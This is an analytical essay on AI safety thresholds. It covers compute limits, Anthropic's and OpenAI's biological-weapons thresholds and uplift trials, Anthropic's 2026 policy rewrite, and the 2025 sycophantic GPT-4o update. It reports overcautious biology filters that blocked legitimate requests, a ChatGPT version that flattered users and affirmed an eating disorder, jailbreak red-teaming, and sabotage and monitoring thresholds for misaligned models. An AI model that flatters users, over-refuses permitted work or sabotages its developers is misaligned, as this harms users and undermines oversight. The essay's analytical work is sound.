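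The US order used 10²⁶ as a temporary threshold until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The department proposed a rule with the same number in September 2024, but the order was revoked before it was clear whether regular updates would follow. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU has the power to update its threshold but no schedule for doing so.

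### Revision on a schedule

Erben and colleagues propose combining the two, with reviews twice a year that consider how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how far efficiency has advanced. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months, so each review would have to set a number that still makes sense at the end of the period. Companies might time their training runs around the reviews, or disclose information selectively to influence them. Partly for this reason, and partly because AI can change a lot in six months, Erben and colleagues also lean towards a permanent expert body that could act at any time.

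A threshold could instead rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. That is close to the number Erben and colleagues think a regulator should examine, and regulators wouldn't have to meet to update the threshold. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because one competitor's huge training run could raise the threshold for everyone. The rule would also miss small models that become dangerous through better methods.

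Even people who want much stricter compute limits accept that the numbers must change. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that could stop training runs above a set size. They concede that better methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Their limit would normally go down, while the one Erben and colleagues recommend would go up. Scheduled reviews can force a decision, but reviewers still have to agree on what the threshold is for.

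Fixing a threshold in advance was meant to stop people from moving it when it became inconvenient, and frequent revision weakens that protection. France and Germany wanted a higher number partly to help their own companies. They may be right that 10²⁵ is too low, but a wish to spare local firms is not evidence about risk. It would help if regulators had to publish their findings on the models between the old threshold and the new one. A schedule of reviews alone offers little protection. NASA held reviews before every shuttle flight and still let its limit on seal damage grow.

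## The biological weapons threshold: a line crossed without a clear answer

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, but even after months of testing may not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model under stricter safeguards because it might have crossed a threshold for such help. Neither company could confirm that its model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic still couldn't nine months later.

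### Two thresholds without numbers

Anthropic's threshold was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments first published in 2023. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline is what the same people could do in up to a year with funding and the online resources of 2023, so it doesn't change as models improve.

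A model above this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. A higher threshold covered models that could help governments' weapons programs.

OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model reaches this level if it can give novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from older tools.

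Neither definition includes a number, so people have to judge what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment did suggest a number, a chance of success above 10 percent. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice. It kept a confidential list of abilities it would find concerning.

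The policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted that it might be unable to rule out the risk for some time, even for models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

### The activations of 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to activate them after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which needed only the ordinary safeguards but had improved on some weapons-related tests. It wanted to practise using the new safeguards before it needed them. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required them and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the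 threshold.

The test results were mixed. Anthropic published them in the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and risks.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without the model is acceptable, and 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
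| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3, and above 80% confirms it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |

The planning test was a small uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Everyone made critical mistakes. The ratio between the two scores, 2.53, was within Anthropic's limit, but the company thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

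That caution seems right, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. Across those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3, well inside the acceptable range, or as high as 6.3, well above the level of significant extra risk. The upper limit of five times was also impossible to reach when people without the model scored 25 percent, because even a perfect score is only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was out of reach too if that means a gain of 80 percentage points. So although the trial could have provided evidence that a model was safe, its main measure could hardly have confirmed that one was dangerous.

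Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 for three days thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found critical errors in its answers that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested.

OpenAI took the same step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

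### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

The quick tests mostly check for knowledge that a model would need to be useful to an attacker. Failing them is therefore good evidence of safety, but a model that passes may still be of little use, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a lot of patience.

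The tests also become less informative as models improve, because more harmless models pass them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of models are dangerous and that all of these pass a certain test. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 20 percent to 71 percent. If 80 percent of harmless models pass, it rises only to 24 percent. The virology questions in the table had this problem by 2025, since even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had considered safe to release under ordinary safeguards, outscored the experts.

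A few weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how well such tests track the real danger. A better way to measure that danger is to put novices in a laboratory and see what they can do.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

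The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used safe materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

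The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

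Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher with AI for 21 of them. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent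 range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models' knowledge didn't transfer easily to beginners. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and chemicals to use, and novices would have struggled to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

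The upper end of the range for a typical task, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its planning test. The two figures measure different things, but the trial counts against the idea that mid-2025 models made novices several times more capable. But Anthropic's threshold allows an attacker up to a year, while participants had 156 hours. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and AI might make more or less difference in those steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

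The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began in June 2025, and the paper came out almost eight months later, in February 2026. Anthropic's policy called for a new round of thorough testing after six months of improvements to a model, or sooner if its abilities had grown enough. The delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones, because the more capable successors of a dangerous model are probably dangerous too, while those of a safe model may not be safe.

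Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one involving physical laboratory work) whose results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. This description fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, who thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operations. They list the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the large AI developers share safety research, as a funder, but not Anthropic. Six days after their paper appeared, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, also described the results of the company's trial as forthcoming. There may have been a second trial, or he may have written his comment before the paper came out. If there was a second trial, the public evidence is incomplete.

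### The same doubt at a higher threshold

By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to settle whether its best models were below the lower threshold. It now used CB-1 to mean abilities relating to known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 to mean those relating to novel weapons, and it routinely treated its leading models as having CB-1 abilities. It was harder to tell whether they had reached CB-2.

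| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but much less clear than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed |

In June Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a much firmer statement of danger than it had made about Opus 4. It still judged the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 makes the same two judgements. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities in July, and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in its September system card.

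Anthropic also updated its policy's threshold for novel weapons during this period, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), so judgements made before and after the update may not be comparable.

Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had a related problem in 2025, when it asked Opus 4 about unusual biological engineering and could interpret the score only by comparing it with the previous model's. The company warned that such comparisons have a "frog-boiling effect" and treated the result as weak evidence.

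### Why one line could not do both jobs

When Anthropic wrote its policy, it hoped that thresholds would guide its own decisions and help persuade others. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to urge governments and competitors to act too. Anthropic now says this mostly didn't work. It added the safeguards, but its own uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders.

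Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He expects a long gap between when a company can no longer show that the risk is low and when it can convince most people that the risk is high. He thinks that if one company slowed down by itself during that gap, most people would see it as crying wolf.

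The cost-loss rule helps explain the gap, because an expensive precaution needs a higher probability of harm to justify it than a cheap one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, filters on one company's models cost 10, and a halt to the whole industry costs 300. If either precaution would prevent the catastrophe, the filters are justified when its probability is above 1 percent, but the halt only when it is above 30 percent. At 10 percent, the company should install the filters and a government would be right to refuse the halt. More accurate tests would show where a model lies between these two thresholds, but the thresholds would remain just as far apart.

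So Karnofsky seems right that a single threshold can't serve both purposes. This is a reason to set separate thresholds, a low one for safeguards that are easy to adopt and a high one for drastic measures, but not necessarily a reason to stop setting them in advance.

Ambiguous evidence may not explain why governments didn't act. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competition and economic growth, and clear evidence might have met the same resistance. California, New York and the EU have moved to make developers publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these rules. But publishing a framework is a much smaller step than the collective action Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt.

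### What acting under doubt achieved

The main defence of the threshold is that it led Anthropic to build safeguards sooner. The most important are classifiers, separate AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it limits how fast data can leave its secure systems so that a thief could not easily copy the model's weights unnoticed.

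Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a shared goal. His view carries some weight because he was arguing for changes to the policy at the time, but it comes from inside the company. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, though they might have done so anyway.

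The safeguards also hindered legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. If Anthropic was right about which blocks to remove, most of the earlier ones had been false alarms that kept biologists from getting answers to legitimate questions. Fable 5 still refused work in areas such as virology and toxicology. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without its strong biology safeguards.

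At the activation in May 2025, Anthropic claimed only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues found little sign that models of that period made novices much more dangerous, which could make the activation look like a false alarm, but nothing in the trial contradicts Anthropic's claim. A precautionary threshold is supposed to lead to action before anyone is sure. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might have begun installing classifiers only around the time of Mythos 5, whose dangers without safeguards it considered much clearer.

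There is little sign that the quiet year after the activation made Anthropic complacent, as safe landings had made NASA. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had reserved the right to remove them, and it said it loosened the biology filters because they blocked too many harmless requests. However, it had not said in advance what evidence would justify returning to the ordinary safeguards. A reassuring trial would have been the obvious evidence, but by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, Anthropic had newer models that the trial had not tested.

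## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite: the dispute over binding thresholds

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models when it could not keep their risks acceptably low. It kept capability thresholds, but crossing the higher ones would no longer require it to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, believes the old promise was distorting the company's work. Critics reply that such a promise is worth having only if the company keeps it when that becomes expensive.

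### What Anthropic had promised

In the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the matching safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to wait.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened an exception in its policy. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Later it allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

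Anthropic had also changed other parts of the policy. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for each safety level ready by the time it built a model that needed the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the dropped promise when Claude Opus 4 came out, noting that Anthropic's web page on the policy's history didn't highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked there did.

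In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. It argued that a few dishonest employees added little to the danger from biological weapons, because a jailbreak would reach many more people. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

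### Version 3.0 and its revisions

In the new policy, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
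| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend similar safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst dangers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-backed thieves |
| Being trusted with so much that sabotage by the AI could lead to catastrophe | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
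| Automating the work of top research teams | Complete security projects, monitor all internal AI development and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic also committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap sets dated goals that are public but not binding. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating high risks and goes ahead largely because its own share of them is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) must approve the report.

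Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety and Anthropic can't yet do the same. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. In April it added a reminder that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances.

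The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to pin down. Until February the lower of two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The rewrite removed it and kept only a much higher one, which a model crosses if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods three times as efficient, for a total gain of

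3 × 3 = 9

Double the pace means two such years in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

In July Anthropic added that the pace of progress must rise. Suppose other sources of progress slowed, so that a year without AI's help would bring only a threefold gain, and AI tools raised this to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not count as crossed because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic added this condition because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

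### Karnofsky's case against the old promises

A company that promises a safeguard years ahead has to guess what it will need. Karnofsky argues that a promise based on a good guess makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a bad guess gets in the way of sensible decisions. Staff may then follow the letter of a rule they think is pointless and come to resent safety rules in general.

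Karnofsky's main example is security. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that they took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. In 2024 he had defended if-then commitments partly because securing the weights would help against most threats. He still considers this extremely important, but is no longer sure it should come first. His account is a firsthand example of crowding out, though he can't say how much broader security work the company would otherwise have done.

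Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to slow down or stop unilaterally. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

The cost-loss rule shows why commercial pressure is more dangerous when crossing a threshold requires an expensive response. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a company under commercial pressure gives that loss half the weight it should. If filters cost 10, the company will install them only when the chance of catastrophe is above 2 percent, although they are justified above 1 percent. If a pause costs 300, it will pause only above 60 percent, although a pause is justified above 30 percent. The same bias makes the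 company wrongly reject filters over a range of 1 percentage point and a pause over a range of 30.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, so the conclusion had little effect on what it did. If crossing the threshold had required a pause, the same subjective judgement would have decided whether Anthropic could carry on with its main business.

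Karnofsky adds that impossible targets stop motivating people. The higher safety levels implied protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. The research organisation RAND had said that its top security standard was not currently achievable. According to Karnofsky, the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared, and staff could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He compares this to a 5-kilometre race, where aiming for a personal record produces a better time than aiming for a world record. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

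His remaining objection is to pausing alone. He expects that it would look like crying wolf and help competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw, so falling behind could weaken Anthropic's case for regulation. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but has very little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance.

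### The case for staying bound

Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum used by many AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He took this as an explicit promise he could hold the company to. If Anthropic had meant to keep its commitments only while competitors made similar ones, he argues, it could have said so plainly. He also thinks a company that can rewrite a promise whenever its leaders disagree with it has not really committed itself.

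Another commenter objected to Karnofsky's description of the rewrite as a normal revision of an early draft. The commenter wrote that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he says he always expected fundamental changes and has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

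His own earlier writing partly supports both sides. In his 2024 paper, he suggested escape clauses for companies whose competitors ignored the rules. He also described if-then commitments as promises to delay development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready, which a reader could easily take to mean that a company would pause alone.

These complaints are about broken expectations, and Anthropic could have avoided many of them by giving the exception more prominence. Mowshowitz's case for binding commitments, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doesn't depend on anyone having been misled. He argues that companies rushing towards a release will rationalise, so they should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. He would let them loosen a rule if they had good evidence, but thinks the standard for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially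 when a release is waiting.

A company can do better by keeping a binding rule even if its judgement is usually good. Suppose it wants to make an exception on ten occasions, and on average nine of them would be harmless. If each pause loses 20 units of value and each wrong exception loses 1,000, pausing every time loses 200, while making every exception loses 1,000 on average. The company is better off keeping the rule, although 90 percent of its pauses are unnecessary.

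Harmless exceptions would also make later ones easier to approve, as safe landings probably did with NASA's waivers. If a company moves a threshold every time a model reaches it, the threshold can't protect against gradual normalization, because it only records what the company has already decided to accept.

Anthropic's procedure is better than NASA's in some ways, because one manager can't change the rules alone. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a log. Karnofsky says the 2026 rewrite took about a year, which suggests the policy was not easy to change. But nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block a change. One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, have a financial interest in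 the outcome.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

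They became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave the promise in place and later use the exception, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. But they wanted more binding commitments of a less demanding kind, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. This seems a good answer to Karnofsky's worry about distorted judgement, because a company has much less reason to dispute a threshold if crossing it only leads to a board meeting.

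### One company or every company

Some of Karnofsky's objections are to fixed thresholds in general, while others are to one company being bound when its competitors aren't. One way to separate them is to imagine a law that bound every developer equally.

The objection to pausing alone would mostly disappear. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of a pause and r the share of the danger that the pause removes. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe satisfies

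p > C / (r × L)

With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 300, a pause that removes all the danger is justified if the probability of the loss is above 30 percent. If a competitor would soon build a similar model, so that the pause removes only 60 percent of the danger, the probability must be above 50 percent. If the pause removes less than 30 percent of the danger, no probability is high enough. A law that stopped every developer would raise that share and make the pause worthwhile again.

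But r also depends on how others react to a pause, which the two sides disagree about most. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects it would mostly have encouraged competitors. No leading developer has tried pausing, so both are guessing. A commenter added that caution depends on what a company does, so a careful developer that speeds up to match a reckless one stops being careful. That weakens the argument that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front.

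A shared law would also make impossible targets matter less, because companies could take years to improve their security without falling behind competitors. Bad guesses would remain, since legislators also have to make predictions, and the EU's compute threshold shows how slowly they may correct their mistakes. Companies would still face pressure to declare a model below a threshold, unless someone outside the company decided.

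Anthropic seems to accept much of this. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough. Its main stated reason for the rewrite is that it was acting alone. It does object to one kind of fixed rule, the detailed list of safeguards written years ahead, which it now considers too rigid. Its recommendations therefore ask for a "strong argument" instead.

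An argument can adapt to new evidence better than a list can, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is good. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic both promises to make a good argument and decides what counts as one. He concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models.

If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should presumably campaign hard for it, and Williams and Freund say it does less than its own reasoning calls for. Karnofsky agrees that the world can't leave safety to the companies, but one commenter complained that such an important statement was a single sentence deep inside a long essay. Habryka thinks that over the previous three years the AI safety community put most of its talent and money into testing and conditional promises, when it could have campaigned for direct limits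 on training compute. Karnofsky replies that he saw even less political support for those limits.

### Risk Reports and goals since February

In its first Risk Report, published with the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about the use of its models, which had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on later evidence, including its own tests.

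The review is encouraging about outside scrutiny and less so about Anthropic's internal checks. Anthropic invited it voluntarily. The policy requires external review only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, however, the Trust has been able to request an external review at any time.

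In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The higher estimate fits Karnofsky's prediction that Risk Reports would be more honest if a bad result didn't force the company to stop. It also fits the critics' worry, because Anthropic reported a higher risk without slowing its development overall.

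The same report disclosed that Anthropic's biological weapons filters had not run on the platforms where people give feedback to train its models, from the launch of ASL-3 in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap began under the old policy and lasted into the new one, so the binding promise had not prevented it. Anthropic might have said less about it without a duty to publish regular reports.

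Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports and changed his mind after reading this one. He wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He was less impressed by the reasoning, because Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. The Trust had not asked for an external review, and he thought it should next time.

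The Roadmap has a mixed record. The table draws on Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Study how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
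| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants can | 1 January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success, because Anthropic had said beforehand how it would judge the result. The company compared an automated system with people who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system needed a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks or months.

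The delay to the isolated research environment also supports Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic moved the project's staff to broad security improvements, the kind of work he thought the old policy had neglected. Under a binding deadline, it might have finished the environment first, even though that project was less useful.

The constitution goal is better evidence for the critics. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment methods thoroughly, probably by trying them on deliberately misaligned models, and it did less of this than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A redundant check may not be worth the effort, but Anthropic would get the same result if the check and the existing reviews missed the same problems. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after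 the target date and has not yet replaced it with another alignment goal.

The fear that other companies would loosen their promises is harder to judge. In 2025, before the rewrite, at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred to the risk from competitors' models, so a company that weakens its policy now may not be copying Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed more outside scrutiny, giving METR more access to private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier assessments. The dates suggest that this work was under way before the companies could have responded to the rewrite. An outside assessor has less reason to declare a model safe than its developer does, although METR can only publish its view and can't stop a release.

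The new policy has not yet had its hardest test. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On one of Anthropic's measures of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic itself will have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, using a definition it has already revised twice since February.

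## The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025: a harm no threshold covered

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how firmly a company should keep to thresholds for dangers it has already listed, but a company can also fail to list a danger. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had revised its safety framework nine days before the release began, and none of its thresholds covered sycophancy.

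The update would be a case of crowding out if work on the listed risks had used up the effort that would have caught the problem. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so there is more evidence than usual about what its staff tested and noticed.

### Released on Thursday, withdrawn on Monday

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

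According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

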